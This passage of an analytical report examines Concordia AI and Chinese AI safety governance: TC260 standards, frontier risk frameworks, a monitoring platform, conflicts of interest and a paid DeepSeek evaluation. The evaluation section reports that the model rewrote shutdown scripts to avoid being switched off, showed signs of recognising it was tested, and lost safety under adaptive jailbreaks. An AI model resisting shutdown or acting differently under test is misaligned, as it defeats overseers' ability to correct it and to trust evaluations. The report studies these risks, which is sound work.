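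TC260's safety framework is voluntary. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says in an editor's note that "the Chinese government" issued it, which makes it sound more official than a committee's guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, was more careful in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen agreed that the framework is not mandatory but called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. Regulators have done this before, when they began to rely on the Basic Requirements while those were also voluntary on paper.

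### Is TC260 moving towards required tests?

Concordia AI has reported several other signs of interest in frontier risks, of varying strength. The most promising is the January 2025 list of possible standards, including some on loss of control, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) featured among its main items. A standard can contain a test, as the Basic Requirements do. But putting a standard on a draft list commits TC260 to very little, and a standard on loss of control could contain only definitions or management advice.

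On 22 September 2025, TC260 published a practice guide on emergency response, with a system for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI noted that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. A company could still use the guide's procedures after a serious loss-of-control incident, and they might limit the damage, but they would not show beforehand whether a model was likely to cause one.

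In 2026, TC260 set up a working group dedicated to AI safety. The subject now has a permanent place in the committee and people whose job is to write standards on it, which makes frontier tests easier to produce. The group could still choose more work on content and data over those tests.

The committee also published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents. It examines how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and identifies 11 threats with measures against each. Concordia AI found that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI also saw "some concern about loss of human control" in measures that limit an agent's autonomy or let people intervene. It was right to word this cautiously, because the same limits would also stop an ordinary agent from deleting the wrong files.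 The report seems to have influenced version 3.0 of the framework, or at least to reflect similar thinking, since the framework's list of agent risks also has separate entries for planning, memory and tool use.

These documents show that TC260 has moved from naming frontier risks to describing them in detail and giving advice about some of them, but not that it has begun to require tests. A requirement would need a defined capability to measure, a method, a threshold and a regulator who acts on the result. The Basic Requirements have all of these for content, with the CAC as the regulator. For frontier risks, Concordia AI's reports describe plans, guidance and research. According to Sheehan's account from July 2026, the tests companies had to run before registration still left out cyberattacks, probably the easiest frontier risk to test.

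The history of the Basic Requirements suggests how long a change would take. TC260 released a first draft in October 2023 and the technical document four months later, when the CAC already had a registration system that needed it. The national standard did not take effect until November 2025, 25 months after the first draft. At that pace, a standard that TC260 began drafting in January 2025 would take effect around February 2027. If the CAC wanted a frontier test sooner, another technical document would be quicker.

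## What does Concordia AI recommend, and how far can Western readers rely on it?

Concordia AI describes far more than it recommends. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* has 107 slides, and only one of them lists proposals. All four are about working with China on international governance:

- agree on joint measures against frontier AI risks, such as international safety standards and evaluations
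- exchange ideas on domestic governance
- speed up technical safety research through academic collaboration and more international funding
- share the benefits of AI widely, for example by including underrepresented languages in new models

Concordia AI doesn't ask the CAC or TC260 to change any rules in these recommendations. It points out in its slides that the Basic Requirements have no concrete measures against frontier risks, but it doesn't propose any. Concordia AI says it advises on policy inside China, so it may well make such suggestions in private, where foreign readers can't assess them.

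Joint standards require people in China and Western countries to talk to each other, and in 2024 few were discussing frontier risks. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between the two sides since 2022, two of which focused on frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company staff or biosecurity specialists.

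The two governments have since made some progress. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, reports that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed at their September 2026 summit to an official dialogue on advanced AI and a communication channel for incidents. Neither measure is a joint standard or evaluation, though the dialogue could lead to one.

Concordia AI's most detailed public advice is for companies.

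### The risk management framework

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose AI. The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release.

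One red line in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. To check for this, developers use WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions about hazardous knowledge and laboratory work.

The framework therefore sets out a defined capability, a test and a consequence for frontier risks, which the Basic Requirements do not. No regulator enforces it, so developers decide whether to adopt it, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores its own test results. The tests are also limited, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a novice through it.

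Tests under the framework came out the same month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones in seven risk areas, and no model reached a red zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. These results are well over a year old and a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

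The framework has since reached version 2.0, which sets red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu AI, published a companion for models whose weights anyone can download. A company with a closed model can restrict access, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses those controls, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set more cautious triggers for open models. To decide how cautious, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope.

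This addresses a gap in the Interim Measures, which don't mention open weights. But Z.AI releases open-weight models itself, so it helped write guidance for its own business. Tse and colleagues spend two pages on the benefits of openness before they turn to the risks. They leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence for including it. That may be a fair reading of the evidence so far, but it is in tension with their own point that nobody can take back an open model. If such a model proved hard to control, its developer could not withdraw every copy.

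### The monitoring platform

Concordia AI also runs its own benchmarks on American and Chinese models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Some measure capability, for instance with hacking exercises, and others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses harmful biology questions or resists a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards). Each model receives capability scores, safety scores and a risk index for each domain. The greatest concern is a highly capable model with weak safeguards.

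The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest risk index of any model had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. On a jailbreak benchmark, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models showed early spikes in risk in three domains and then improved, while the biological risk of Tencent's models rose steeply.

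In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may reflect changes to the tests or scoring in the new version, but the direction is the same as in 2025.

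The 2025 rankings are also some evidence of Concordia AI's independence. The two model families with the most consistently low risk were American, and an organisation that wanted to flatter Chinese companies would be unlikely to publish that result.

### Its Western audience

Concordia AI shared its first report at Bletchley Park and briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It also briefed Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By May 2024, its newsletter had more than 700 subscribers from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media. Concordia AI took part in the French AI Action Summit in early 2025.

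Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence by experts from many countries. This adds to the ties between Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment.

The delegation that visited OpenAI in October 2026 also attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and events around the United Nations General Assembly, according to Maxwell, who drew on a Politico report of 18 November. Tse and Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international coordination to slow the development of more powerful systems. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

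Concordia AI is probably a main source on Chinese AI policy for some of these listeners, so even small errors, such as calling the Basic Requirements a national standard before they became one, can spread widely.

### Funding and conflicts of interest

Concordia AI reports no government funding and says it is not affiliated with any government or political group. It discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says none of its financial dealings with them were related to the 2024 report. The disclosure doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether the report assesses any of Concordia AI's clients. It also doesn't give amounts or name any donors.

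Concordia AI's expert post on a committee of the government-overseen Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance raises a similar problem. *The State of AI Safety in China* calls that committee the alliance's most active group on frontier safety, but mentions Concordia AI's role only 28 slides later. The assessment may still be correct. According to the same slide, the committee's safety benchmark mostly tests content and data security, plus two supposed signs of AI "consciousness": hostility to humanity and appeals for rights.

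A committee position like this probably helps Concordia AI's reporting. People inside a committee can learn which drafts are progressing, who supports them and what an unclear phrase is supposed to mean, while a foreign researcher with only the published text has to guess. But an organisation that needs officials and companies to keep inviting it also has reasons to criticise them mildly and to avoid some subjects.

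Censorship is the clearest example. The 2024 report doesn't discuss whether the content rules do harm. China Media Project examined how those rules affect models by asking three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's named some, but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. A reader of Concordia AI's reports would learn that companies must test for violations of core socialist values, but not how that requirement affects answers about Uyghurs.

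Concordia AI also promotes international cooperation, and foreign governments are more likely to cooperate if they think China takes frontier risks seriously. Concordia AI therefore has a reason to highlight encouraging signs. For example, the 2024 report counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety, up from about six, but the count does not show how small a share of Chinese AI research those papers might be. The report also includes discouraging signs. The government's main annual policy report didn't mention large models, and published material on senior leaders' visits to AI laboratories mentioned safety only briefly, on one presentation slide.

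Concordia AI's ties to the West could also affect its choices. Tse is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, according to SCAI. Concordia AI took its definition of frontier risk from a British summit. Some Chinese officials might reasonably object that it judges their rules by foreign priorities.

Its relations with developers have changed the most. In May 2024, it criticised what three of them had disclosed about safety:

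| Developer | Criticism in May 2024 | Later relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Said it had reduced "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal, without explaining how it measured this | Co-author of the risk framework, 2025 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) | Defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content | Co-author of the open-weight framework, 2026 |
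| DeepSeek | Discussed no safety benchmarks in its paper on DeepSeek-V2 | Paid for a safety evaluation, 2026 |

Concordia AI may have persuaded these developers to adopt some of the measures it had found missing. It has also become somewhat less independent of them, which readers should keep in mind when its newsletter covers their models.

### The evaluation that DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, is the best test so far of whether the organisation can criticise a client. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

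Several findings are unflattering. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra filters around the model) and in 12% with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI also found that the model could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities and that it beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks.

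Concordia AI's overall verdict was more favourable. It found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas tested, and that its safety had improved substantially over the previous version. Concordia AI was comparing a client's model with a group that included GLM 5.3, whose developer, Z.AI, had co-written a framework with Concordia AI that same month.

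The terms protect the findings from interference, but, as is usual with paid evaluation, the client still chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one next time. Tse, who runs the business, also co-wrote the report. Independent evaluators could help by repeating the tests.

Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised it was being tested, including on the shutdown benchmark, and advised caution with those results. It tested the model only through an API, without examining its internal workings. Such tests don't measure what happens when someone downloads the weights and trains the safeguards away, which is one of the main dangers described in the open-weight framework.

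The European AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be. The selection criteria included experience in evaluating general-purpose models, so this is useful outside evidence of Concordia AI's competence, though it doesn't certify that the organisation meets any independence rules.

### Do Chinese safety statements lead to action?

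The larger doubt is about China. Concordia AI could report every official statement accurately and still mislead readers if the statements have little effect.

China Media Project makes a version of this argument. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which Singer took as a sign of consensus with Western developers. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the content security standards, and China Media Project infers that the companies probably understand "safety" as the party does, with political security first. Its essay names Singer, Matt Sheehan and Anthropic's Jack Clark as seeing too much convergence. It doesn't name Concordia AI, but the criticism applies there too, because Concordia AI's 2024 report also described "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". The report's evidence for this was mostly diplomatic, such as China's signature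 on the Bletchley Declaration and a joint statement with France. That evidence shows that China is willing to sign agreements and hold talks, but it reveals little about what Chinese companies do.

Other evidence suggests that China puts development ahead of safety. The Carnegie Endowment found that safety had become a legitimate policy priority there, but one that ranked below faster economic growth. SCSP reported that when American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

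Some of this may reflect confidence rather than indifference. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could simply shut down a rogue AI, black out the internet and detain those responsible. That confidence is hard to reconcile with China's support for open models, which Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, describes as the country's bet for the year. Chinese police can shut down a data centre in China, but not copies of a Chinese model running on thousands of computers abroad.

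SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, has produced the strongest numbers on the sceptics' side. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch. Nine is very few, even though the companies may have run tests privately and many of the 857 models were presumably too weak to pose frontier risks.

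A sceptic could also draw much of the case against Chinese commitment from Concordia AI's own findings, which partly answers the worry that Concordia AI makes China look good. In 2024 it called companies' internal ethics practices "largely a black box". It also warned that outsiders could hardly verify a claim by Ant Group, a financial technology company, that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. In 2025, Concordia AI wrote that it was unclear how China would implement its new global action plan on AI. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

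The companies show signs of change. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI's Kimi was curbing cyber offence. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Another sign is that DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation, which costs more than signing a pledge. But the results came out more than three months after the August date in the model's name, too late to help anyone decide whether to use it at launch.
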